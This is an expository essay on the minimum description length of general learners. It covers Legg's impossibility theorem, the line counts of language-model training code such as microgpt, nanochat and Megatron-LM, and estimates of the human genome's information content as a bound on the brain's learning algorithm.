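A system of axioms that proves only true statements cannot prove, for large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, we could write a program that searches all proofs in order until it finds one of this kind, then outputs the predictor. This program needs only the axioms, a search loop and the number n, so its length grows like log n. The predictor it outputs can hardly be more complex than the program. But by the main theorem, the predictor must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction when n is large.

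So there is some m beyond which no such proof exists, even though infinitely many predictors have the property. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable axioms and computers. The argument closely follows the proof of Chaitin's theorem about the complexity of strings.

Legg infers that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental, which goes further than the theorem does. Anyone can write down the predictor described above and prove that it works if the stored number is h, but for large n nobody can prove that a particular number is the right one. The theorem also applies only to the claim that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to complexity n, so it doesn't rule out proofs of weaker guarantees. Legg's paper contains a useful proof of this kind.

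### From Putnam to Sterkenburg

The flipping argument is older than Legg's paper. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal method. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can meet both requirements, though each seems reasonable on its own.

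According to Legg, the statistician Philip Dawid made a similar point about probability forecasts in 1985. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Dawid noted that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences, and that a system for a family of distributions must be more complex than a system for any one of them. Vladimir V'yugin later proved that an efficient procedure with access to random bits can produce sequences that, with high probability, no computable forecasting system can predict. Legg measured both the predictors and the sequences by Kolmogorov complexity, which turned the impossibility result into a bound on the predictor's length.

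*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) discusses the theorem alongside error bounds for Bayesian learners, which, like Solomonoff induction, weigh many hypotheses by how well they fit the data. The bounds hold only if the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. This is a reason to include as many as possible, but a learner that includes every computable hypothesis is not itself computable.

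Sterkenburg presents the modern form of Solomonoff induction, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, as an attempt to escape Putnam's dilemma. It relaxes the second requirement, so that a program only has to approximate the underlying probabilities from below. The class of such probability assignments contains one that covers all the others. But this does not extend to the predictions, because a second construction defeats any universal predictor whose predictions a program can approximate from below. The construction prints ones until the approximation shows that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then prints a 0 and starts again. A universal predictor must reach that probability each time, since the sequence might continue with ones forever. It therefore gives the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely many times on a computable sequence.

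Someone who wants to use Solomonoff induction has to decide when to stop approximating and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor, and a sequence made of the opposite of each of its predictions defeats it. If no program can make the decision, the procedure is not a usable method. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

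### A one-megabyte learner

Suppose the shortest version of some learner, including all the software it needs, takes up one megabyte, or eight million bits. Then some program of about eight million bits prints an endless sequence that the learner gets wrong at every step. The learner therefore can't learn to predict every sequence that a program of up to, say, 8.1 million bits can print.

This is a worst-case result. The program that prints the defeating sequence contains a copy of the learner and runs it before printing each bit. Weather, prose and protein shapes do not arise this way. The closest real case is probably an opponent who has a copy of the learner and plays a guessing game against it. A longer learner would do no better, because the opponent could copy that one too. Random choices would help more, as long as the opponent could not predict them.

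If human brains are computable, the theorem applies to them too, and for any given person there is a sequence they would fail to predict. We don't usually take this as evidence that people lack general intelligence, so it would be odd to take a similar failure as evidence that a machine lacks it.

Lattimore and Hutter reply to the no-free-lunch theorems that structured problems should count for more. This does not remove Legg's limit, because the sequence that defeats the learner also has structure. But it suggests that one failure may matter little. A sequence with a complexity of eight million bits gets a weight of roughly 2<sup>−8,000,000</sup> in the Solomonoff prior, so failing on it would have almost no effect on the learner's average performance.

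Legg's own lemma about fast sequences further limits the theorem's relevance. It describes a single predictor, with a short program, that learns every sequence whose n-th bit appears within 2<sup>n</sup> steps for all sufficiently large n. After reading n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps. It then predicts the next bit printed by the first program whose output matches the data and extends beyond it. Almost every sequence we could ever compute is fast enough for this predictor to learn. Even a sequence that took an exascale supercomputer a year per bit would be within the limit from about the 92nd bit onwards.

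The proof also works with any computable time limit that grows faster than 2<sup>n</sup>, so a sequence that only long predictors can learn must take longer to compute than any time limit with a short description allows. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute", and the theorem requires a long learner only because it includes them.

### What happens when computation is limited

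The lemma does not show that a practical learner can be short. After 100 bits, its predictor would need about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps to make its next guess. It may also make an enormous number of mistakes, because it has to eliminate every wrong program that comes before the right one. If the right program has b bits, there can be about 2<sup>b</sup> wrong ones before it.

The program that defeats a learner by flipping its guesses runs nearly as fast as the learner. If the learner takes one second per guess, the program takes about one second per bit. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, since flipping a bit takes almost no time. So a short, fast learner fails on some source that is about as short and nearly as fast, which is a more realistic limitation than the original theorem.

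Cryptography gives examples that don't involve copying the learner. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. If a 256-bit key produces a million bits and the generator's code is short, Solomonoff induction's total log loss would be at most a few thousand bits, whereas assigning each bit a probability of one half gives a loss of a million bits. Fortnow (2026) proves in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that, among the efficient models he considers, any that fits the generator's output at least as well as coin-flip probabilities do must be very close to those probabilities.

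This holds even for models with a lot of stored information, as long as their size is at most polynomial in the length of the string. A longer learner would therefore do no better on such data unless the extra bits contained the key or a way to break the generator. Fortnow thinks trained models handle a complicated world largely by treating what they can't compute as chance. Such a model can be very useful without being close to universal.

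### The dispute over what the theorem means for AI

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, have repeatedly cited Legg's theorem as proof that great intelligence must be highly complex. Some interpret it to mean that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is equally complex. They infer that AI will inevitably become harder to interpret as it improves, and some use the theorem to explain why early attempts to design a transparent AI from mathematical principles failed.

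No computable learner is universal, and each extra bit of sequence complexity that a learner is guaranteed to handle requires about one more bit of program. But a simple learner can still predict some complex sequences, such as Legg's example of a random string followed by zeros. Legg's theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to complexity n, which is much harder than learning a particular sequence of complexity n. The theorem also doesn't imply that better AI must be less transparent. The extra bits in Legg's construction are one very long number, whose meaning is clear even though nobody can compute it.

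Cole Wyeth, who researches the theory of AIXI, reads the theorem more carefully. His *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) cites it as one reason to expect intelligent algorithms to become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance, but argues that they can start from a simple "kernel". He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise.

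Wyeth's *Paradigms for computation* (2025) states that the theorem essentially rules out a simple, general, high-performance *online* learner, meaning one we judge by the predictions it makes while it is still learning. The essay also warns against an "easy misapplication" of the theorem to language models. People rely on a language model's predictions only after it has read a huge amount of text, and the bound applies to whatever program does the predicting. By then that program includes the weights, so it may be far longer than the training script. An adversary who has the script but not the training text can't run the trained model, and so can't construct the sequence that defeats it. Wyeth's simplest example is a short program that reads a description of another learner from the beginning of its input and then runs that learner, which can be as complex as we like.

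This seems right, and it removes the apparent conflict between the theorem and a short core. It does not mean that training gives a model the universal power that the theorem shows short programs cannot have. Length is necessary for that power but not sufficient, because the extra bits have to be the right ones. Legg's predictor needs h, or something equally informative about which programs run forever, and there is no reason to expect text from the internet to contain this. Fortnow compares a model's weights to what complexity theorists call advice, which is information that a program receives from outside instead of computing it for each input. The number h is advice in a similar sense, but no procedure can produce it for every n, whereas ordinary training can produce weights from data.

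Wyeth's claim about online learners also seems too strong. If "general" means able to learn every sequence that anyone could feasibly compute, Legg's lemma provides a simple online learner that is general, although it is hopelessly slow and may need far too much data. To rule out a short core of practical use, someone would have to prove that no short program can learn the kinds of sequences we actually encounter with realistic amounts of computation and data. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors and asking how quickly a predictor learns, but warns that this problem is much harder to analyse.

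## How long the code of working learning systems is

The theorems so far do not establish how long a learner must be to run on a real computer and learn from ordinary data. For language models, working systems put a fairly low upper bound on that length, because several programmers have tried to write the shortest trainer they could.

### The smallest complete trainers

Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, presents a program of 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model without any numerical library. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and has spent a decade simplifying such programs. This one learns from a list of about 32,000 first names, and for each name it goes through the same steps:

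1. Replace each letter with a number.
2. Run the letters through a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to get a probability for every possible next letter.
3. Measure the error, which is larger the lower the probability of the letter that actually came next.
4. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
5. Adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

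After training on 1,000 names, the program has reduced its error from about 3.3, the value for random guessing, to about 2.37, and can generate new names such as "kamon" and "karai". The file is about 9 kilobytes long, including comments. Its network has only 4,192 weights, which would take up 8.4 kilobytes at two bytes each, so here the learning program is about as long as the trained model.

Code for training a usable chatbot is longer. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) covers every stage, from preparing the vocabulary to a web page for chatting with the trained model, in 8,304 lines and 333,989 characters. About 6% of the code is HTML. The cheapest standard run produces a model with about 561 million weights, according to Willison (2025). *nanochat-d24* (2026) ports the main training stages to a single file of about 2,000 lines and trains a model with 1.38 billion weights.

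Companies use larger frameworks that spread the work over many chips. *PithTrain* (2026) introduces a compact framework of the same name and gives line counts for it and three established ones. The paper also reports timings for several of the four on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights.

| System | Lines of code | Size of code | Weights in the model | Size of weights | Weights ÷ code |
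|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | 9 KB | 4,192 | 8.4 KB | 0.9 |
| nanochat, 20 layers | 8,304 | 334 KB | 561 million | 1.1 GB | 3,400 |
| nanochat, 32 layers | 8,304 | 334 KB | 1.9 billion | 3.8 GB | 11,000 |
| nanochat-d24 | 2,000 | 80 KB | 1.38 billion | 2.8 GB | 35,000 |
| PithTrain | 11,000 | 0.4 MB | 120 billion | 240 GB | 550,000 |
| TorchTitan | 38,000 | 1.5 MB | 120 billion | 240 GB | 160,000 |
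| Megatron-LM | 149,000 | 6 MB | 120 billion | 240 GB | 40,000 |

The sizes assume two bytes per weight. For the last four systems, they also assume 40 characters per line, the average in nanochat. For each of the three large frameworks, the model is one it ran in a speed test, not one it trained from start to finish.

The last column depends mostly on the size of the chosen network. A user can go from 20 to 26 layers in nanochat by downloading more text, changing the number of layers and halving a batch size. The 2026 version sets up each model in a series from its number of layers alone. The weights can therefore grow by gigabytes without the learner's code getting longer.

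Compressed code length is a better upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity than raw code length, ignoring the fixed length of the decompressor. Common compression programs usually reduce source code to between a third and a quarter of its length. That would bring microgpt to roughly 3 kilobytes (24,000 bits), nanochat to about 100 kilobytes and Megatron-LM to about 2 megabytes. Even without counting the Python interpreter, microgpt is more than ten times as long as Levin search in binary lambda calculus, but it finishes in about a minute.

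The longest frameworks, such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, are long because they support many kinds of models, hardware and training methods and have accumulated code over years, not because they learn better. On GPT-OSS-120B, *PithTrain* reports 312,400 tokens (word fragments) per second for the compact framework and 209,100 for Megatron-LM, though Megatron-LM was slightly faster on a smaller model. The comparison is a little unfair because the 11,000-line figure comes from an earlier version of PithTrain, before its developers adopted newer tools for writing fast chip code.

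Line counts also vary with what people include. *TorchTitan* (2024) lists 93,000 lines for Megatron-LM's core and 269,000 with utilities, neither of which is close to PithTrain's count of 149,000. The same paper lists 9,000 lines in total for TorchTitan, compared with 38,000 two years later, though some of that difference is probably real growth.

### What else to count

People who debate takeoff have disagreed about what these code lengths mean. The lengths matter to them partly because the economist Robin Hanson argued that programmers would need to enter knowledge by hand until AI systems had enough of it to read and learn for themselves. If so, source code should be long and grow as systems improve, so short source code that isn't growing would be evidence against his argument.

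A common objection to the comparison is that scripts are short because much of the code they depend on is in libraries. The optimizer, which computes how to adjust the weights, may be one line in a script but hundreds in the library it calls. Some would also count the hardware. Others reply that the size of these libraries is irrelevant, because anyone who thinks of a better algorithm can use them as they are. They argue that the important quantity for takeoff is how much programmers still have to invent.

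The answer depends heavily on this choice. microgpt is 9 kilobytes long, a complete chatbot pipeline is 334 kilobytes, and a framework for very large models is up to 6 megabytes. All but microgpt rely on PyTorch, a numerical library of well over a million lines, which adds more than 40 megabytes at 40 characters a line. The Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system on most machines that run these systems, has tens of millions of lines and would add more than a gigabyte. Compilers and the software that controls the chips would add still more.

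Most of this code does nothing for a particular learner. Much of the Linux kernel, for example, consists of drivers for devices that a given machine doesn't have. Nicholas Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* describes a program that can run OpenAI's GPT-2, but not train it, in about 3,000 bytes of C, including 700 for the basic matrix library. Training takes more code. Willison (2024), in *llm.c*, describes another Karpathy program that trains GPT-2 in just over 1,000 lines of C, on top of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Wang (2026) reports that nanochat's code for training with 8-bit numbers is about 150 lines long, compared with about 2,000 in a general-purpose library.

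The libraries and chips mainly provide speed. microgpt contains its own short version of the method that PyTorch uses to calculate the effect of each weight on the error. According to Karpathy, the two are algorithmically identical, and the rest of a production system is "just efficiency". But efficiency determines whether the learner is useful. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each letter or token, and by that count microgpt performs roughly three million useful operations per second on a laptop. nanochat's cheapest run takes 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which would take about 400,000 years at microgpt's speed. nanochat completes it in four hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

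The chips account for much of that difference, and it is hard to say how many bits a chip design contains. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, but many are in copies of the same blocks, so the shortest description of the chip would be far shorter than a list of its transistors. A hardware design belongs in the count only if we limit the learner's running time, and K includes no such limit.

### Data, settings and post-training

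nanochat's 8,304 lines also leave out most of the work on the training text, because the program downloads a collection that other people have already cleaned. Production teams remove duplicates, filter for quality and choose how much text to take from each source. The code for this need not be long, but it may depend on another trained model. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, the web text that nanochat uses, selected pages with a classifier that had learned from the ratings of Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe an open model of 400 billion weights whose 17 trillion training tokens include synthetic text. If we counted the models that rate or write training text as part of the learner, it would grow by hundreds of gigabytes. It makes more sense to count their output as data, since no programmer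 wrote those weights either.

A language model's vocabulary is a similar case. Trinity Large's is a list of 200,000 tokens that takes up more than a megabyte, and a short algorithm compiled it from about 48 gigabytes of text. The list has to match the weights exactly. Cooper (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that a published copy of the chatbot produced gibberish after its vocabulary files and weights no longer matched. The learner therefore includes the algorithm that compiled the list but not the list itself, which is part of the trained model.

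Developers still add some knowledge by hand. Sirovatka and colleagues split long numbers into groups of three digits from the right, which earlier research had found improves arithmetic. For example, 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, so each group always stands for the same place value. This rule is knowledge about a particular domain, as Hanson expected, but it takes up only a few lines of code and is very little compared with what the model learns from text.

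Tuned settings are even shorter. When early training runs of Trinity Large became unstable, Sirovatka and colleagues made changes that included a new rule for balancing work between the model's subnetworks. The rule consists of a few formulas with three constants (0.0005, 0.5 and 2). A full list of settings for a large model might come to a few kilobytes. But Karpathy warns that mistakes in these settings can waste millions of dollars of computation.

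Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant or an agent. In the first stage, developers continue the same training on example conversations instead of web text. In the second, the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *nanochat-d24*, the score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 0% for the base model to 10.2% after the first stage and 16.5% after the second. The code for both stages is part of the same 2,000 lines.

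An agent that writes software needs more than this, including computers to practise on and programs that check its work. The code for these could easily be longer than the learner's. If a company wrote 10,000 practice tasks with 100 lines of code each, that would be a million lines, or 40 megabytes. By the definitions used here the tasks are data, because the model learns from them, but people may have to write them one by one. Writing these tasks is the part of current AI development that looks most like Hanson's picture. How much it matters depends on how well skills from some tasks carry over to others, and on how much of the writing AI can do itself.

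Both sides of the dispute about libraries seem right about different questions. A count of the bits in a practical learner has to include the library functions it uses, though not the rest of the library. But we can leave out existing code when estimating how much work researchers still have to do to get a better algorithm, as long as that algorithm resembles current ones. Engineers have optimized today's chips and libraries for multiplying large matrices, so a learner built on very different operations might need years of new engineering before it ran fast enough for researchers to see its value.

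### Short code and long searches

The table gives the length of code that people wrote, not the length of the shortest possible learner or the effort needed to find it. Programmers write code for others to read and reuse, which makes it longer than necessary. The shortest possible code is therefore shorter than anything in the table, but nobody knows by how much.

microgpt is an uncertain upper bound for the learner behind the strongest language models. Someone could enlarge its network by changing a few numbers, but it runs too slowly for anyone to test whether a huge version would train properly. Karpathy says that none of the additions in production systems change the core algorithm, but he also says that they make it work at scale. nanochat is better evidence because people have trained models with it, although Karpathy describes those models as naive and far behind GPT-5, a model from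 2025. For a model as large as Trinity Large, the safer upper bound is megabytes of framework code plus the library functions it calls.

An algorithm's length hardly reflects the effort of finding it. To choose the amount of training text, nanochat's developers tried six network depths at each of four computing budgets, according to Wang. The 24 combinations led to a ratio of about 10.5 tokens per weight, which takes four characters to write down. Failed experiments may add nothing to the code. Sirovatka and colleagues tried a vocabulary with tokens spanning several words, which shortened English text by about 29%, but dropped it because the model's performance did not improve in their small-scale tests.

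In March 2026 OpenAI launched Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best language model in ten minutes on eight H100s. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, with lower being better. OpenAI limited the weights and training code together to 16 megabytes. The baseline entry's code took up 47,642 bytes, or 0.3% of that limit.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed all 2,037 code changes proposed during the 43-day contest. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, a 13.6% improvement, and single techniques rarely contributed more than 1%. The score fell by about 0.10 in the first five days and by only about 0.06 in the next thirty. Participants achieved 0.032 of the early gain by letting the model see more of the preceding text during the test, rather than by improving how it learned.

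Most techniques also looked less useful when Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared only the strong entries with one another. Their figures are correlations, since entries that used a technique usually differed in other ways too. But they cite a controlled 2021 study by Sharan Narang and colleagues that had a similar result. It tested dozens of published changes to the transformer, and almost none reliably beat the original.

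Recording only whether each of the 2,037 proposals improved on the best score so far takes at most 2,037 bits, or about 255 bytes. The scores themselves contain somewhat more information, but six weeks of trial and error by a large community can still add very little to the length of a program. Blind search would have taken far too long, as the running time of Levin search shows. The participants succeeded because they started from a working program and already knew which kinds of changes had helped elsewhere.

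The contest shows that even short changes can take many attempts to find. This weakens one part of the "one algorithm" argument, the claim that a simple technology may take few steps to discover. However, participants were refining a method that already worked, with a limit of ten minutes per training run, and each refinement brought only a small gain. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about the discovery of a new kind of learner, where one short idea might bring a much larger gain.

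## What the human genome says about the length of a learner

Training code puts an upper bound of a few megabytes, plus some library functions, on the learner behind current language models. The human brain, a learner that nobody programmed, gives another. Parents pass on DNA to a child but no part of a brain, so the instructions for growing a brain, including the rules by which it changes with experience, must fit into the genome, a complete set of human DNA. If the genome is short, a general learner doesn't need a very long description.

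### How many megabytes

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each base pair is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most cells hold two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil pointed out in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that some sequences in the genome repeat hundreds of thousands of times. Gizmodo reported his estimate that lossless compression would reduce the genome to 50 megabytes, with half of that, 25 megabytes or about a million lines of code, assigned to the brain. Real compression programs do much worse. According to Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the best shorten a genome by only about 25%, unless they can refer to another human genome. Repeats make up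 50 to 60% of our DNA, but many copies have mutated in different ways, so a compressor can't treat them as identical.

Leaving out DNA that has no function saves far more. Biologists estimate how much is functional by comparing species. Harmful mutations tend to die out, so DNA that matters changes more slowly than the rest. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) used this method to estimate the functional share at 8.2%, or about 253 million base pairs. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that a newer comparison of 240 mammal species raised the estimate to at least 11.6%, or 332 million base pairs, of which 101 million could be pinpointed individually.

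| What we count | Base pairs | Size at two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3.1 billion | 775 MB |
| Whole genome, compressed by 25% | 3.1 billion | 580 MB |
| Functional DNA, newer estimate | 332 million | 83 MB |
| Functional DNA, Rands and colleagues | 253 million | 63 MB |
| Functional bases that biologists can pinpoint | 101 million | 25 MB |

Kurzweil's 50 megabytes is therefore not far off as an estimate of functional DNA, though lossless compression doesn't shrink the genome that far. Counting only the roughly 1% of DNA that codes for proteins would give a much smaller number, but would leave out the DNA that switches genes on and off. A biologist quoted in Quanta Magazine (2026) considers the genes "probably not the most interesting part of the genome". About half of the 101 million pinpointed bases lie outside the protein-coding DNA.

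Dynomight's definition is closer to what we want. It is the length of the shortest description of someone's DNA that would still produce a person who looks and behaves the same. Dynomight says nobody really knows this length, but guesses that 2% to 25% of the 12 billion bits in both copies of the genome would be enough, or 30 to 375 megabytes. (The figures in the essay are twice as large because Dynomight counted the two bits per base twice.)

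Nobody knows the brain's share either. Kurzweil's figure of one half is a guess, and since many genes work in several organs, the share may not have a precise value. Half of the newer estimate would be about 40 megabytes, or a million lines at 40 characters a line. That is several times as long as Megatron-LM, the longest training framework considered above. So the genome doesn't show that a learner can be as short as a few pages. It is still useful evidence, because the brain needs far less data to learn than a language model does.

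### Listing the connections would take far more

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, connect to one another at synapses, and these connections probably store much of what a person learns. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) estimates how many bits it would take to list the connections, leaving out their strengths. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, there are 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and the list takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes.

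The list is about 600,000 times as long as the whole genome and more than five million times as long as the functional part. The example language model, with 70 billion weights, was seven million times as long as its training script once trained. The similarity between the last two ratios is a coincidence, but in both cases the learner is tiny compared with what it becomes.

A genome could list every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits, while its genome has room for 200 million. The wiring is largely the same from worm to worm. A mammal's genome is too small for such a list, so it can only contain rules for wiring. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

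### Humans and chimpanzees

The physicist Michael Nielsen tries to narrow the estimate in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, as much as 25 million English words or thirty King James Bibles. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could understand that much, though perhaps no single person ever could.

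*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome can't be matched one-to-one with that of another ape. Even the low end is about three times Nielsen's 125 million base pairs. But the parts that older comparisons missed are mostly repetitive, and many of the differences probably have no effect. If 11.6% of Nielsen's 250 million bits fell in functional DNA, and half of those concerned the brain, the brain-related difference would be less than two megabytes. The true figure could be lower, since functional DNA changes more slowly.

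Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, gives a far lower estimate of the information needed to build a human intelligence rather than an unintelligent animal. Smith treats the proteins in human cells as a bottleneck that the information must pass through, and arrives at 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the model, with an upper bound four times as large. These estimates seem too low if gene regulation matters as much as biologists now think.

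All these comparisons estimate the conditional complexity K(y|z), the length of the edit that turns another animal's design, z, into the human design, y. A short edit could make a large difference by adding more of what was already there, such as neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. If it uses none, most of the learner is in the DNA we share with other mammals, and 16 megabytes is not an upper bound on its length. Nielsen accepts this possibility but guesses that the most interesting principles are in the DNA that differs.

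### Is the cortex one learner?

Some people make the stronger claim that most of the human learner is a single design repeated many times. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a simple and fairly uniform structure. Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that all important mental skills are learned, and that the genome supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. Area V1, which handles the first stage of vision in the cortex, has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it takes more DNA to specify than a smaller area, since the same pattern just repeats more often.

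Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, calls the cortex "(more-or-less) a uniform randomly-initialized learning algorithm" and thinks it is the main source of human intelligence. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, although evolution had not selected it for any of them. He expects a very fast takeoff once somebody works out how the cortex learns.

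The best-known evidence is an experiment, published in 2000, in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed groups of neurons that responded to particular orientations, arranged in a map like that of the visual cortex, though less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. Nielsen finds this astonishing but warns that the tests covered only very crude aspects of sight. Cannell adds that people can learn to interpret camera images that a device presses onto the tongue, and that some blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex.

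On the other hand, the same brain functions appear in the same places in almost everyone. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* cites two language areas as examples. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and one of Paul Broca's patients could say only "tan". Damage to Wernicke's area impairs language in a different way. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, concluded from such evidence that the brain is an assembly of hundreds of different machines and that intelligence comes from their diversity.

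The nerves from the eyes always reach the cortex at the same place, so even a uniform learner would develop vision there in everyone. Fixed locations are therefore weak evidence against such a learner. A uniform learner does not as easily explain why monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, which Zador cites as a sign of innate wiring. Zador also reports that people who lose a certain area that processes faces never fully recover that ability. If the cortex were completely interchangeable, we might expect a neighbouring area to take over, although adult brains may be less flexible than those of newborn ferrets.

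The cortex is probably uniform enough for one basic design to serve many senses, though local variations matter. Zador roughly agrees, noting that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring but that each has its own peculiarities. This uniformity would make the description of the cortex much shorter than its size suggests, but it doesn't show that the repeating unit is simple. Byrnes says that nobody knows how that unit works and that dozens of theories disagree about what each layer does. A commenter on the essay thinks the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide and that the brain seems far more complex.

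### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that evolution has compressed it into wiring rules. He calls the limit on how much the genome can hold the "genomic bottleneck". His examples include colts, which walk within hours of birth, and spiders, which are born ready to hunt. Deer mice of different species dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Zador's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one that might seem to favour Cannell and Byrnes, which is that a genome this small can't contain much innate skill.

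Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether such compression is possible in artificial networks. They used a large network that performs a task and a much smaller "genomic" network that generates the large one's weights. Each neuron in the large network has a label, for example a string of ten bits. The genomic network reads the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two:

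1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the genomic network to output the large network's new weights, given the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the genomic network's output, which is only approximately the same.
4. Return to step 1. For recognising handwritten digits, the team repeated this 500 times.

Finally, they generated the large network again and tested it without further training, the equivalent of testing an animal at birth.

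| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Skill at "birth" | Skill after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | 3,570-fold | nearly full score | full score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to full score | full score |

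Random guessing would score 10% on the digits and photographs. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so it depended on where each weight went, not just on the overall mix of values.

These ratios are far below the several million that a human brain would require. They also depend on how many unneeded weights the large network had. Shuvaev and colleagues note that standard pruning methods can remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss. Much higher ratios are possible in principle for larger networks, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons: doubling the neurons adds just one bit to each label. But nobody has shown that a network compressed that much would retain complex skills.

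For the length of a learner, the absolute size matters more than the ratio. The genomic network that reached 94% on digits has 1,973 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. Functional human DNA could hold roughly 10,000 descriptions of that length. DNA also has to specify the rest of the body and may store network descriptions less efficiently, but a small genome doesn't rule out a large stock of instincts.

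On the photographs, a network that started with more skill improved no faster from there than an ordinary network trained to the same level. Compressed knowledge of digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Knowledge of photographs helped with house numbers, and the compressed version helped as much as the full set of weights. In HalfCheetah, ordinarily trained agents often tumbled or slid on their backs, while the compressed agents ran normally and adapted faster when the team increased gravity by 50%. So the bottleneck sometimes selects for more general solutions, but the experiments compressed the results of learning and left the learning algorithm unchanged.

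### What comes from outside the genome

Critics of the genome argument object that the cell carries information too, since DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell and its chemistry are the universal computer, and the genome is a program for it. To run that program on an ordinary computer, we would need an interpreter that simulates a growing embryo, as well as a description of the fertilised egg. The laws of physics are short, but simulating an embryo from them would take an impractical amount of computation, and a faster simulator might be very long. So 83 megabytes is not, strictly speaking, a bound on the length of a human-level learner in Python.

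This objection would be serious if the cell itself contained a design for a learner, but that seems unlikely, because bacteria use nearly the same genetic code and similar machinery for making proteins, and they have no brains. Much of the cell's other machinery is made of proteins whose genes are already counted. Chemistry adds much detail to a growing brain, but the same chemistry acts in a worm, so the difference between a worm's brain and ours has to come mostly from the DNA.

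The genome can also leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Zador's example is the map of space in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map comes from the place. By the definitions used here, that content is data, not part of the learner. But a learner may depend on getting the right data. Human children grow up with people who feed them, talk to them and correct them, and the same algorithm might learn much less without this. Anyone who copied it into a machine would have to supply similar experience or add bits to the algorithm to compensate.

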